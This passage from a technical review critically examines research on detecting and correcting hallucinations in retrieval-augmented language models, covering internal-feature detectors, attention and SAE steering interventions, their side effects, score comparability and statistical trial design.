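The detector did well on questions after training on summaries, but it was near chance on summaries after training on business descriptions. Transfer between datasets was just as uneven. A detector trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact (news summaries by older models) and 0.764 on TofuEval (meeting summaries), but one trained on AggreFact scored 0.533 on RAGTruth. Varied training data evidently helps, as it did for the graph-based detector by Zhao and colleagues.

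Xiong and colleagues also tried transcoder features, the kind that attribution graphs use. With Llama 3.2 1B, the detector's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth was 78.1% with SAE features and 77.8% with transcoder features. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported answers and the accuracy on unsupported answers. SAE features did better on one of the other two datasets, and transcoder features did better on the other.

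Both types worked better with values from before the activation threshold. On TofuEval, SAE features reached 68.7% with these values and 56.4% with the usual values from after the threshold. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they lack this extra information.

### What the features respond to

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to precise numbers that the passages don't support. In one RAGTruth example, a news article reported that the eligibility period for a military medal had been renewed from January 1, without giving a year. The summary gave the date as "January 1, 2021", and the feature was strongly active on the invented year. The activation dropped when Xiong and colleagues added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. The feature therefore seems to depend on how the summary relates to the article, not just on the presence of a date. The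 researchers chose the examples by hand, one for each RAGTruth task, so it isn't clear how consistently the feature behaves this way.

A second feature activates just before the model makes up a number, for instance on the last word of "at the age of". Setting it to zero didn't stop Llama 3.1 8B from making up an age, but raising it made the model write "an unspecified age" instead. The feature predicts errors, but it seems to represent that the information is missing, so suppressing it would be the wrong fix.

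### Comparing runs with and without the documents

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, try to locate the unsupported words within an answer. An open model processes the finished answer once with the documents and once without them. For each answer token $i$, they subtract the two final-layer vectors:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}.$$

The idea is that the documents should change the representation of a supported word more, or more coherently, than that of an invented one. But a later word can depend on the documents through an earlier part of the answer. If the model has already copied "James Canter" from the cast list, a second mention may hardly depend on the list itself. Furumai and colleagues therefore also compute

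$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to an earlier answer token $j$. This removes the part of the change that earlier answer tokens could have passed on. A small neural network, trained on token labels, uses both vectors to score each token.

The last step smooths the scores because human annotators mark whole phrases. It assumes that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. If a token scores 0.9 and the tokens on either side score 0.1, its score falls to about 0.11.

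With Llama 3.1 8B as the reading model, CORTEX scored a token-level AUROC of 0.928 on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 0.895 for an adapted version of RAGLens. Much of that lead came from CORTEX's smoothing of its scores. When Furumai and colleagues smoothed the RAGLens scores too, RAGLens's AUROC rose to 0.930. CORTEX still had higher average precision (0.569 against 0.519), which is a more informative measure here because only about one token in 20 is unsupported.

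For whole answers, CORTEX had the highest AUROC in two of six combinations of model and dataset, and RAGLens or a simple hidden-state probe scored highest in the other four. The probe reached 0.886 on RAGTruth's questions with Llama 3.1 8B, close to 0.901 for RAGLens and 0.896 for CORTEX. Probes evidently work much better here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests on arithmetic and logic.

Comparing the two runs measures how much the documents influence the answer. Documents can support an answer that the model produced from memory without their influence, as with the after-the-fact citations that Wallat and colleagues found. A distractor can also strongly change the representation of "Tim McGraw". The trained classifier may learn to handle some of these cases, but the difference between the runs alone doesn't identify them.

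### A second model that processes the finished answer

A detector can use the internal signals of a second model instead of the one that wrote the answer. CORTEX treats every answer as if it came from a closed model, and Tan and colleagues' classifier also reached an F1 of 0.754 on answers by GPT-4.1 mini. Internal signals can therefore be used to check answers from commercial products. But because these signals come from the second model, they can't explain why the first one made its mistake.

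Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, tested seven open-weight proxy analyzers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They measured 18 signals, including each head's attention to the source document, the spread of that attention, the size of the feed-forward outputs and the overlap in wording. One of the 18 was the verdict of a separate text-only checker, HHEM-2.1. A combination of four standard classifiers used these signals to estimate whether the answer was supported. Trained on RAGTruth, it had an AUROC of 0.814 to 0.837, and the result with the smallest model was within about 0.01 of the result with the largest.

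Singh and colleagues present this as an improvement of 7.4 to 10.3 percentage points over ReDeEP, but the two sets of scores come from different test answers. Singh and colleagues randomly split 15,090 answers, the size of RAGTruth's official training set, into training, validation and test data, so their test answers are probably not the standard ones. RAGTruth also has answers by six models to each prompt, and they don't mention keeping all six in the same split. If they didn't, more than 99% of their test answers shared a question and documents with an answer in the training data.

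They also report that the two kinds of attention signal account for over 88% of the importance in one of their classifiers. But for the smallest model, these signals make up 672 of the 743 inputs, or 90%, so attention would get about the same share if every input mattered equally.

### Checkers that use only the text

The simplest alternative is a program that compares the answer with the documents and ignores internal signals. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Singh and colleagues kept out of their training data, the text-only checker MiniCheck-FT5 had a balanced accuracy of 75.0%, while their seven detectors scored between 67.1% and 69.9%. They attribute the gap to training on documents cut to 1,200 characters, since the benchmark's documents average about 3,000. They expect training on longer texts to close most of the gap, but haven't yet shown this.

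GPT-5 also did better than internal signals in the tests by Tan and colleagues. Given only the documents, question and answer, it had an F1 score of 0.844 on answers by Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 0.747 for their classifier. On answers by GPT-4.1 mini, the scores were closer, at 0.769 and 0.754. GPT-5 is a much larger model, so the classifier could still be cheaper. It had fewer false alarms on both sets, but missed a third of the errors in the GPT-4.1 mini answers.

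In their main comparison, Xiong and colleagues, who developed RAGLens, did not test it against such strong detectors. One of the text-based baselines was Llama 2 13B fine-tuned as a checker, which had a balanced accuracy of 63.5%, against 75.8% for RAGLens. They cite MiniCheck and HHEM-2.1 but don't include them in that comparison.

### Which scores can be compared

The table gives one main result for each method. "Support" means that the labels record whether the documents support the answer.

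| Detector | Model used | Test answers | Labels | Labelled training answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, by the same model | Support, human | For tuning | AUROC 0.746 |
| LUMINA | Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, by the same model | Support, human | None | AUROC 0.765 |
| RAGLens | Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, by the same model | Support, human | RAGTruth training set | AUROC 0.841 |
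| RAGLens, retested | Llama 3.1 8B | RAGTruth questions, by six models | Support, human | 4,530 | AUROC 0.901 |
| CORTEX | Llama 3.1 8B | RAGTruth questions, by six models | Support, human | 4,530, labelled by token | AUROC 0.896 |
| Proxy analyser | Qwen2.5 7B | RAGTruth, by six models, different split | Support, human | 10,563 | AUROC 0.834 |
| InterpDetect | Qwen3 0.6B | Financial reports, by the same model | Support, automatic | About 1,670 | F1 0.747 |
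| GPT-5, text only | GPT-5 | Financial reports, by Qwen3 0.6B | Support, automatic | None | F1 0.844 |
| MiniCheck-FT5, text only | MiniCheck-FT5 | LLM-AggreFact | Support, human | Other data | Balanced accuracy 75.0% |
| Graph detector by Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Multi-hop questions, by the same model | Correctness, LLM judge | Up to 500 per question set | Accuracy 11.53% above self-judging |

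The first three rows can in principle be compared with each other, as can the two for Llama 3.1 8B and the two for financial reports. The other rows differ in their answers, labels or measures, so CORTEX's score of 0.896 doesn't show that it is better than the version of RAGLens that scored 0.841.

Even the first three rows need some caution, because the same baseline can get very different scores in different papers. For P(True), which asks a model whether an answer is true, Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.709 on the Llama 2 7B answers, while *LUMINA* reports 0.520. Xiong and colleagues also give four baselines the same scores on Llama 2 7B as on 13B, to four decimal places. The two models wrote different answers, so some of these figures are probably mistakes. RAGLens leads ReDeEP by a wide margin, and an independent retest by Furumai and colleagues supports the method, but the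 gap of 0.02 between ReDeEP and LUMINA in the table means little.

None of the five studies includes a detector based on attribution graphs among its baselines, so they don't show whether a graph is worth the extra computation. To find out, researchers would have to train a graph detector, a hidden-state probe and RAGLens on the same multi-hop answers, labeled for correctness, and test them alongside a text-only checker.

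### Revising answers after a warning

A detector can also help correct an answer if the system passes its warning back to the model. Xiong and colleagues tried this with 450 RAGTruth answers by Llama 2 7B. In one version, they told the model that its answer contained hallucinations and asked it to revise the text. In the other, they also listed the phrases where the RAGLens features had been most active. Three LLM judges assessed all the answers, and two people assessed 45 of them. The table shows the share they judged to contain unsupported text.

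| Judge | Original | After a general warning | After a warning with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.78% | 42.22% | 39.11% |
| GPT-4o | 37.78% | 36.44% | 34.22% |
| o3 | 64.44% | 60.44% | 58.88% |
| Human raters (45 answers) | 71.11% | 62.22% | 55.56% |

All the judges found fewer unsupported answers after the revisions, but the drop was modest, from 197 to 176 by Llama 3.3's count and from 32 to 25 by the human count. The differences between judges were much larger. For the same 450 original answers, o3's rate of unsupported answers was 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

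The experiment has no control group. A model may improve some answers whenever someone tells it to look for errors, whether or not a detector has found any. The general warning partly serves as a control for the list of phrases, and every judge found that the list improved the answers further. But a list of random phrases might have helped too, since any list gives the model something specific to check or delete. Xiong and colleagues also don't report whether the revised answers lost correct information. This matters because a model can easily delete most of an answer and leave the rest better supported.

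## Changing the computation to prevent errors

Researchers can intervene while a model writes, for example by scaling its attention weights or adding a vector to its residual stream. This can prevent a mistake, whereas a warning prompts the model to revise its answer after making one. Interventions also test explanations of why the model fails. If wrong answers come from too much early reliance on the passages, as Guo and colleagues concluded, then reducing that reliance should correct some of them. Several interventions have corrected wrong answers, but researchers often don't report how many right answers became wrong, or whether a simpler fix would have worked as well.

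### Three changes to attention

Guo and colleagues changed the attention of Llama 3 8B in three ways without retraining it. In early layers, they multiplied the attention weights between question tokens by 1.5, to strengthen the processing of the question, and those involving the passages by 0.5. In later layers, they multiplied the attention weights between the question and the model's own output by 1.5, so that the question would keep influencing the answer. They treat layers 0 to 7 as early in their analysis, but don't list the layers they changed.

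They write these changes as $Q \to Q$, $* \to Ex$ and $Q \to In$, where $Q$ is the question, $Ex$ the retrieved text, $In$ the model's output and $*$ any region. The arrow could mean two things. In an attribution graph, it points in the direction information moves, so $Q \to In$ means that information moves from the question to the output. In descriptions of attention, it often points from the attending token to the attended token, so $Q \to In$ would mean that information moves from the output to the question.

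| Change | If the arrow follows information | If the arrow follows attention |
|---|---|---|
| $Q \to Q$, × 1.5 | Question tokens draw more on the question | The same |
| $* \to Ex$, × 0.5 | Passage tokens draw less on all tokens | All tokens draw less on the passages |
| $Q \to In$, × 1.5 | Output tokens draw more on the question | No effect |

"No effect" follows from the causal mask. The question comes before the output, so its tokens give the output an attention weight of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by 1.5. The change to $Q \to In$ can therefore work only if the arrow points in the direction information flows. But Guo and colleagues write that halving $* \to Ex$ reduces the influence of the retrieved tokens, which is true only if the arrow points from the tokens that attend to the tokens they attend to. Either their program uses a different arrow convention for each change,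 or one of the changes doesn't do what they intended, but their description doesn't show which.

Under both meanings, passage tokens draw less on one another in the early layers. In a cast list, that could weaken the link the model needs between "McGraw" and "James Canter". The change also halves the weights for the cast list and for a distractor alike, so it can't favour the right evidence directly. Any better choice of evidence would have to come from better processing of the question.

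### Scaling without restoring the total

The attention weights at each position normally add up to 1. Guo and colleagues rescale them just before the head uses them to mix information, and don't mention restoring the total to 1. For example, a token in the cast list might give 0.9 of its attention to passage tokens and 0.1 to the instruction. If the program halves the weights on the passages, the weights become 0.45 and 0.1, for a total of 0.55. The balance of attention shifts slightly toward the instruction, but the head also adds a much weaker signal to the residual stream.

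*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention steering as a change to the scores that go into the softmax, so the weights still add up to 1. Adding $\ln c_j$ to the score $s_j$ of token $j$ gives the weight

$$a'_j = \frac{c_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_k c_k\, e^{s_k}},$$

which is the same as multiplying the original weight by $c_j$ and then restoring the total. In the example, the weights would become 0.82 and 0.18. One such method, PASTA, steers selected heads, which researchers usually have to pick out in advance. Another, SpotLight, steers every head and adjusts the boost so that the instructions get at least a set share of the attention.

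The difference affects what we can conclude from the experiment. If the arrow in $* \to Ex$ follows the flow of information, the program halves every attention weight at each passage token. Rescaling the weights to their original total would completely undo this, so the change would only weaken early attention. Some of the gain in accuracy could then come from weakening the early heads, without any shift in where they attend. A control run could weaken the same heads by the same amount while keeping the proportions of their attention fixed.

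### How solid the gain is

With all three changes in place, accuracy on the 667 Mix-MuSiQue questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of 5.1 percentage points, or about 34 questions. Guo and colleagues report the relative gain, which is 9%. "James Canter" is one of the answers the changes corrected.

Whether a net gain of 34 could be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Let $b$ be the number of wrong answers that turned right and $c$ the number of right answers that turned wrong. If the changes had no systematic effect, an answer that flipped would be equally likely to flip either way. McNemar's test for paired results uses

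$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}},$$

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The totals fix $b - c$ at 34 but leave $b + c$ open:

| Right answers that turned wrong | Share of all right answers | Wrong answers that turned right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 34 | < 0.001 |
| 50 | 13% | 84 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 27% | 134 | 0.026 |
| 134 | 36% | 168 | 0.050 |

The gain stops being significant once about 134 of the 377 right answers turn wrong. That is close to the 145 or so we would expect to turn wrong if the new answers had no relation to the old ones. So random flips are an unlikely explanation for the gain on these questions.

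The number of spoiled answers also matters in practice. A change that fixes 34 answers and spoils none could stay on all the time, but one that fixes 134 and spoils 100 would be useful mainly with a detector that identifies when to switch it on, because left on it would spoil more than a quarter of the right answers.

A more serious concern is that the same 667 questions were used for both the diagnosis and the test. The diagnosis supplied only three rough directions of change, so reusing the questions probably did little harm there. But Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose the multipliers. If they tried several settings on these questions and kept the best, the reported gain is too high. Suppose none of the settings really helped, and each turned 60 right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right. The net change would vary by about 11 answers from one setting to the next,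 and the best of 20 independent settings would show a gain of about 20. So tuning alone probably didn't produce the gain of 34, but it could account for a good part of it.

Even a real gain wouldn't confirm the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues don't report testing each change separately or reweighting randomly chosen tokens by the same amounts. They conclude that the intervention reshaped the routing inside the model, but they report only accuracy, not new attribution graphs. One of the three changes may have produced the entire gain, for a reason unrelated to how the model processes the question.

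Accuracy also doesn't show whether the intervention made the model more likely to answer instead of abstaining. In their other printed success, the question about the Allied landing near the Sahel, the answer changed from "Not mentioned" to the right date. If a passage contained the date, the model used its evidence better, but if none did, it may have recalled a well-known date after the intervention weakened the passages' influence. Accuracy would rise either way. It would also rise if the model generally guessed more often instead of abstaining, since an abstention already counts as wrong and some guesses are right.

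### Strengthening heads and weakening feed-forward layers

Sun and colleagues had the opposite diagnosis, and their method, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), pushes the model towards the retrieved text. Before the model selects a token, a program computes the token's ReDeEP score. The program intervenes only if the score is above a threshold, multiplying the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the knowledge FFNs by a number below 1. The multipliers were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, and 2 and 0.5 on Dolly, a second collection of summaries and questions with accurate documents.

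In the earlier invented example, the heads favoured "James" by 3 and the feed-forward layers favoured "Tim" by 4, so "Tim" won by 1. If copying heads and knowledge FFNs made all of these contributions, and effects on later layers are ignored, the milder multipliers make the heads favour "James" by 6 and the feed-forward layers favour "Tim" by 2, so "James" wins by 4. With the stronger multipliers, "James" wins by 14.2, which makes it practically certain. But if the heads had copied "Tim" from a passage about the song, AARF would have made "Tim" practically certain, so the method is better suited to details the model invents than to names it copies from the wrong passage.

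To evaluate AARF, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o read the documents and pick the more truthful of the modified and unmodified models' answers. They show the win rates only in a chart and conclude that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". Their prompt labelled the answers "AARF" and "Baseline", listed the AARF answer first and discouraged ties. Labels and order can bias a judge, and discouraging ties can turn a trivial difference into a win. Truthfulness was also the only criterion, so an answer that left out half of the relevant facts could still win.

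It's also unclear how much of the model AARF changes. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the best token-level detector used 30 of the 32 feed-forward layers. If AARF weakened the same 30, it would cut the output of nearly every feed-forward layer to a fifth at each flagged token, and the model could hardly keep writing normal text. The actual set was probably smaller, but Sun and colleagues give only the multipliers and thresholds. They also don't report a control that boosts other heads or weakens other layers, although they used such controls in their earlier causal test.

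### What one repaired answer proves

Zhao and colleagues used an attribution graph to choose a much more precise intervention. Llama 3.1 8B had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105 instead of 147. Their detector, CRV, flagged the multiplication as wrong, partly because one feature in a late layer was unusually active. Using the graph, they found a last-layer transcoder feature associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set that feature to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 and reached 147.

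In a second case, they amplified a feature. The problem was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly calculated 5 + 36 = 41, but then misread the leading minus sign and wrote −1 − 41 = −42. When they amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

The text before the intervention was the same in both runs, so these repairs show that the features affected the two answers, but not that the features caused the original mistakes. Changing some other feature might also have corrected the answers, and Zhao and colleagues don't report testing random features for comparison.

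The feature in the first case is in the last layer, which also limits what we can learn from it about reasoning. No later layer can process what the feature adds, so at that position it can only raise or lower the scores of possible next tokens. The wrong step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". The intervention may have only made "Multiply" less likely, and the model then continued correctly from "Add". If so, blocking "Multiply" at that point would have fixed the answer without a graph.

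Two successes are also weak evidence of how often the method works. Even if these were the only two attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 16% to 100%. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of attempts, and any failures would lower the rate. They call the first repair a proof of concept and say it is not a general-purpose solution.

Turning it into one would take a rule for choosing which feature to change and whether to strengthen or weaken it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could see that multiplication had to be weakened in one of the two problems and strengthened in the other. To test a rule, they would have to apply it to every step CRV flags, including the many correct steps flagged by mistake, and count how many errors it fixes and how many it introduces.

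### Steering models towards the retrieved text

Other researchers have tested interventions on hundreds of questions, mostly to make a model follow a passage that contradicts its memory. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the inside of the model alone. It runs the model with and without the passages and exaggerates the difference. With a strength of $\alpha$, the score of each possible next token $t$ becomes

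$$(1 + \alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with}}(t) - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without}}(t).$$

Suppose "James" has a logit of 2.0 with the passages and 0 without them, while "Tim" has 2.5 and 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$, "James" gets 4.0 and "Tim" gets 3.5, so the method corrects the answer. But if the passages had raised the logit of "Tim" from 0.2 to 2.5, "Tim" would get 4.8, and its lead over "James" would grow from 0.5 to 0.8. Like AARF, this kind of decoding can correct a wrong answer that comes from memory, but it can also strengthen one that comes from a distractor.

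SAE steering adds the decoder vector $d_i$ of a chosen feature to the residual stream, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i.$$

The difficulty is choosing the features. SPARE, the best-known method for conflicts between a retrieved passage and the model's memory, picks the ones whose activity is most closely related to whether the model follows the passage. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that SPARE selected the intended source 10% more accurately than similar methods and 15% more accurately than contrastive decoding, the family that includes context-aware decoding.

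*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the features SPARE selects do little on their own, and that some single features work better than the whole set. The paper's method, KPI, boosts one candidate feature at a time and records the five features whose activations rise most in each layer from the candidate's own onward. It links the candidate to those features to form a graph, then keeps the features with many incoming links. KPI then finds the layer where steering these features works best, and steers the ones in that layer and earlier layers. For Gemma 2 9B, this left only eight features.

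Of the methods here, KPI comes closest to a graph-guided intervention that researchers have tested on a reasonable number of questions. Zhang and colleagues found the links in its graph by changing features. They decided against an attribution graph, which is traced back from the output, because tracing takes too much computation on long contexts and produces a graph that fits only one prompt. The links were similar whether they used 200 example questions or ten.

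They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets whose passages contain a substituted answer, and kept only the questions where the model ignored the substitution. For example, a passage states that Toronto is the capital of Canada, but the model still answers "Ottawa". An intervention succeeds if the model switches to "Toronto". The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and dataset, except for the last column, which comes from separate questions where the passage agrees with the model's memory.

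| Method | Followed the altered passage | Right answers when there was no conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.4% | 99.6% |
| Context-aware decoding | 13.8% | – |
| Prompting (in-context learning) | 14.2% | – |
| STA (SAE steering) | 36.2% | – |
| SPARE (SAE steering) | 56.7% | 84.9% |
| KPI (SAE steering) | 66.8% | 96.6% |

SAE steering clearly beat prompting and context-aware decoding at this task. KPI's lead over SPARE is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18%, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of the lead comes from one model on one dataset, Gemma 2 9B on Macnoise, where they say SPARE had selected the wrong layers. The choice of layers seems to matter a great deal. *REAL* (2025) applied SPARE's method to Llama 3 8B in layers 5, 11 and 12 as well as SPARE's own layers 13 to 16, and reports substantially better results on the same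 two datasets.

In the same experiment, boosting a key feature in Gemma 2 9B made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage, which may be how the steering works. Basu and colleagues produced a similar switch by increasing attention directly, so steering a feature and steering attention may be two ways of doing the same thing.

However, following the passage is the wrong goal in many RAG failures. In these tests, a model succeeds by repeating a false statement, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model should follow the retrieved evidence. The small models in Setiawan's study already repeated planted names too readily, and this kind of steering could make that problem worse. It also wouldn't obviously help in the "Tim McGraw" case, because the passages probably contain both the right name and the wrong one.

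Pushing a model towards its memory instead seems to be harder. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) found that researchers can induce copying from the context more easily than recall. It also describes an experiment by Minder and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to choose between context and memory and found a single direction in one layer that can shift a model towards either. Using this direction to prevent errors requires another way to determine which source is right.

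### Side effects

The last column of the table shows the cost of steering. SPARE spoiled about 15% of the answers to questions without a conflict, and 23% in the worst case, Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap. KPI spoiled 3% on average and never more than 5%. If an intervention corrects a share $g$ of the answers where the model wrongly ignores the passage, and spoils a share $l$ of the rest, it improves overall accuracy only if the first kind makes up more than

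$$\frac{l}{g + l}$$

of all questions. Using the averages in the table, that is 21% for SPARE and 4.4% for KPI. In a system where the model ignores a correct passage on one question in 50, leaving either method on all the time would do more harm than good.

Prompting and fine-tuning have side effects too. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested both on conflicts between a model's memory and the output of a tool, such as a database lookup. They supplied the tool's output and checked the model's own answer beforehand, so they knew which source was right. Without any intervention, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the tool in 86% to 93% of cases when it was correct, but kept their own correct answer in only 7% to 17% of cases when the tool was wrong.

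Warning Llama 3.1 8B that the tool might be unreliable made it keep its correct answer 13 percentage points more often. But it also followed correct tools 7 points less often, and it abstained 61 points less often when the tool returned only an error message. Asking the model to judge which source was more likely to be right made it keep its correct answer 32 points more often, follow correct tools 9 points less often, and abstain after error messages 54 points less often. When a third prompt let the model abstain and report the disagreement, its use of correct tools fell from 88% to 24%.

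Supervised fine-tuning on example answers gave mixed results. Gemma 2 9B kept its correct answers more often (up 17 points) and also followed correct tools more often, so its judgement improved. Mistral 7B kept its correct answers more often (up 42 points) but followed correct tools less often (down 28 points), so it had mostly learned to distrust tools. Across all the experiments, 19 of 20 combinations of method and model made the model less likely to abstain after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

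Guo and colleagues measured none of these effects. They tested their changes only on questions that mix supporting and distracting passages. Halving the early attention to the passages could easily hurt performance when every passage is relevant, or when the model has to detect that the evidence is missing.

### Changing the text instead

A system can also improve the prompt without changing the computation. *AttnComp* uses the middle-layer heads that attend to relevant evidence to shorten the context before the model answers. The method in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* hides the whole context by default. When the model needs information, the method reveals only short windows around the tokens that the currently active retrieval heads attend to most. For groups of cooperating models, *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) keeps the full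 text but selects the relevant sentences and changes the computation to boost attention to them. It also boosts attention to the current question, so that the selected text doesn't outweigh it.

All three methods first decide which parts of the text are relevant. Being selective is an advantage over scaling the weights of every passage equally, but the methods fail if they select the wrong text. For example, on a multi-hop question, a selector might keep the passages about Tim McGraw but drop the cast list needed to answer it.

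Reranking, which moves the most relevant passages to the front, could have a larger effect than the attention changes. In *Lost at the End*, image-reading models gained 16 to 26 points when the supporting passage moved from last place to first. A real reranker would gain less, and models that read only text may behave differently. But the gain is large enough that anyone proposing an internal change worth 5 points should compare it with reranking.

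An even simpler fix for an error like "Tim McGraw" may be to tell the model in the prompt to check that its final answer is the kind of thing the question asks for, in this case a character and not a singer. Neither this instruction nor reranking needs access to the weights, so both would also work with commercial models. Guo and colleagues compare their intervention only with the unmodified model, so their results don't show whether it works better than such an instruction.

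### What a convincing trial would include

Varlamov and colleagues provide a good model for such a trial. They decided in advance that a method would count as successful only if it made the model keep its correct answers significantly more often, without a detectable drop in its use of correct tools. They trained on one half of the questions, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. They kept questions that shared an underlying fact in the same half. A trial on MuSiQue would also need to keep related questions together, because two of its chained questions can share a hop.

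They also repeated every test with three wordings of the instructions. The share of correct answers that a single unmodified model kept varied by 7 to 15 points between wordings. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B followed correct tools 9 points less often after they removed a sentence that said only that the tool could not be called again. These figures come from a different task, but a 5-point gain measured with a single wording looks small next to them.

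To test the attention changes, researchers would first check that the passages contain the needed evidence, then choose the multipliers on one set of questions and test them on another. They would test the three changes separately and together. They would also apply the same multipliers to many random groups of tokens, matched in size to the intended groups, both with and without restoring the totals. If the intended version did no better than most of the random ones, the explanation about question processing would be wrong, even if accuracy rose.

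The intervention should be compared with simpler baselines on the same questions: an instruction to check the answer against the question, a reranker, and a prompt with only the supporting passages. The last isn't available in practice, but it shows how much the distractors reduce accuracy and therefore how much any method could recover. Rebuilding the attribution graphs under the intervention would show whether routing changed in the intended direction, and whether the answers that improved were the ones where it changed most.

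The results should show which answers the intervention fixed and which it made worse, and should label separately whether each answer is correct and whether the passages support it. Further test sets should cover questions without distractors, questions the model should decline to answer because the evidence is missing, questions with a false passage, and ordinary tasks without retrieval.

Such a trial needs more questions than Mix-MuSiQue has. If a share $f$ of the answers flips in either direction and the net gain is $d$, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

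$$n \approx \frac{7.85\, f}{d^2}.$$

If 20% of the answers flip between correct and incorrect, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 630 questions, so 667 is just enough to test the combined intervention. Detecting a gain of only 2 points from one of the three changes would take about 3,900. MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions, and the intervention adds almost no computation to a normal run, so a 3,900-question trial would be feasible.
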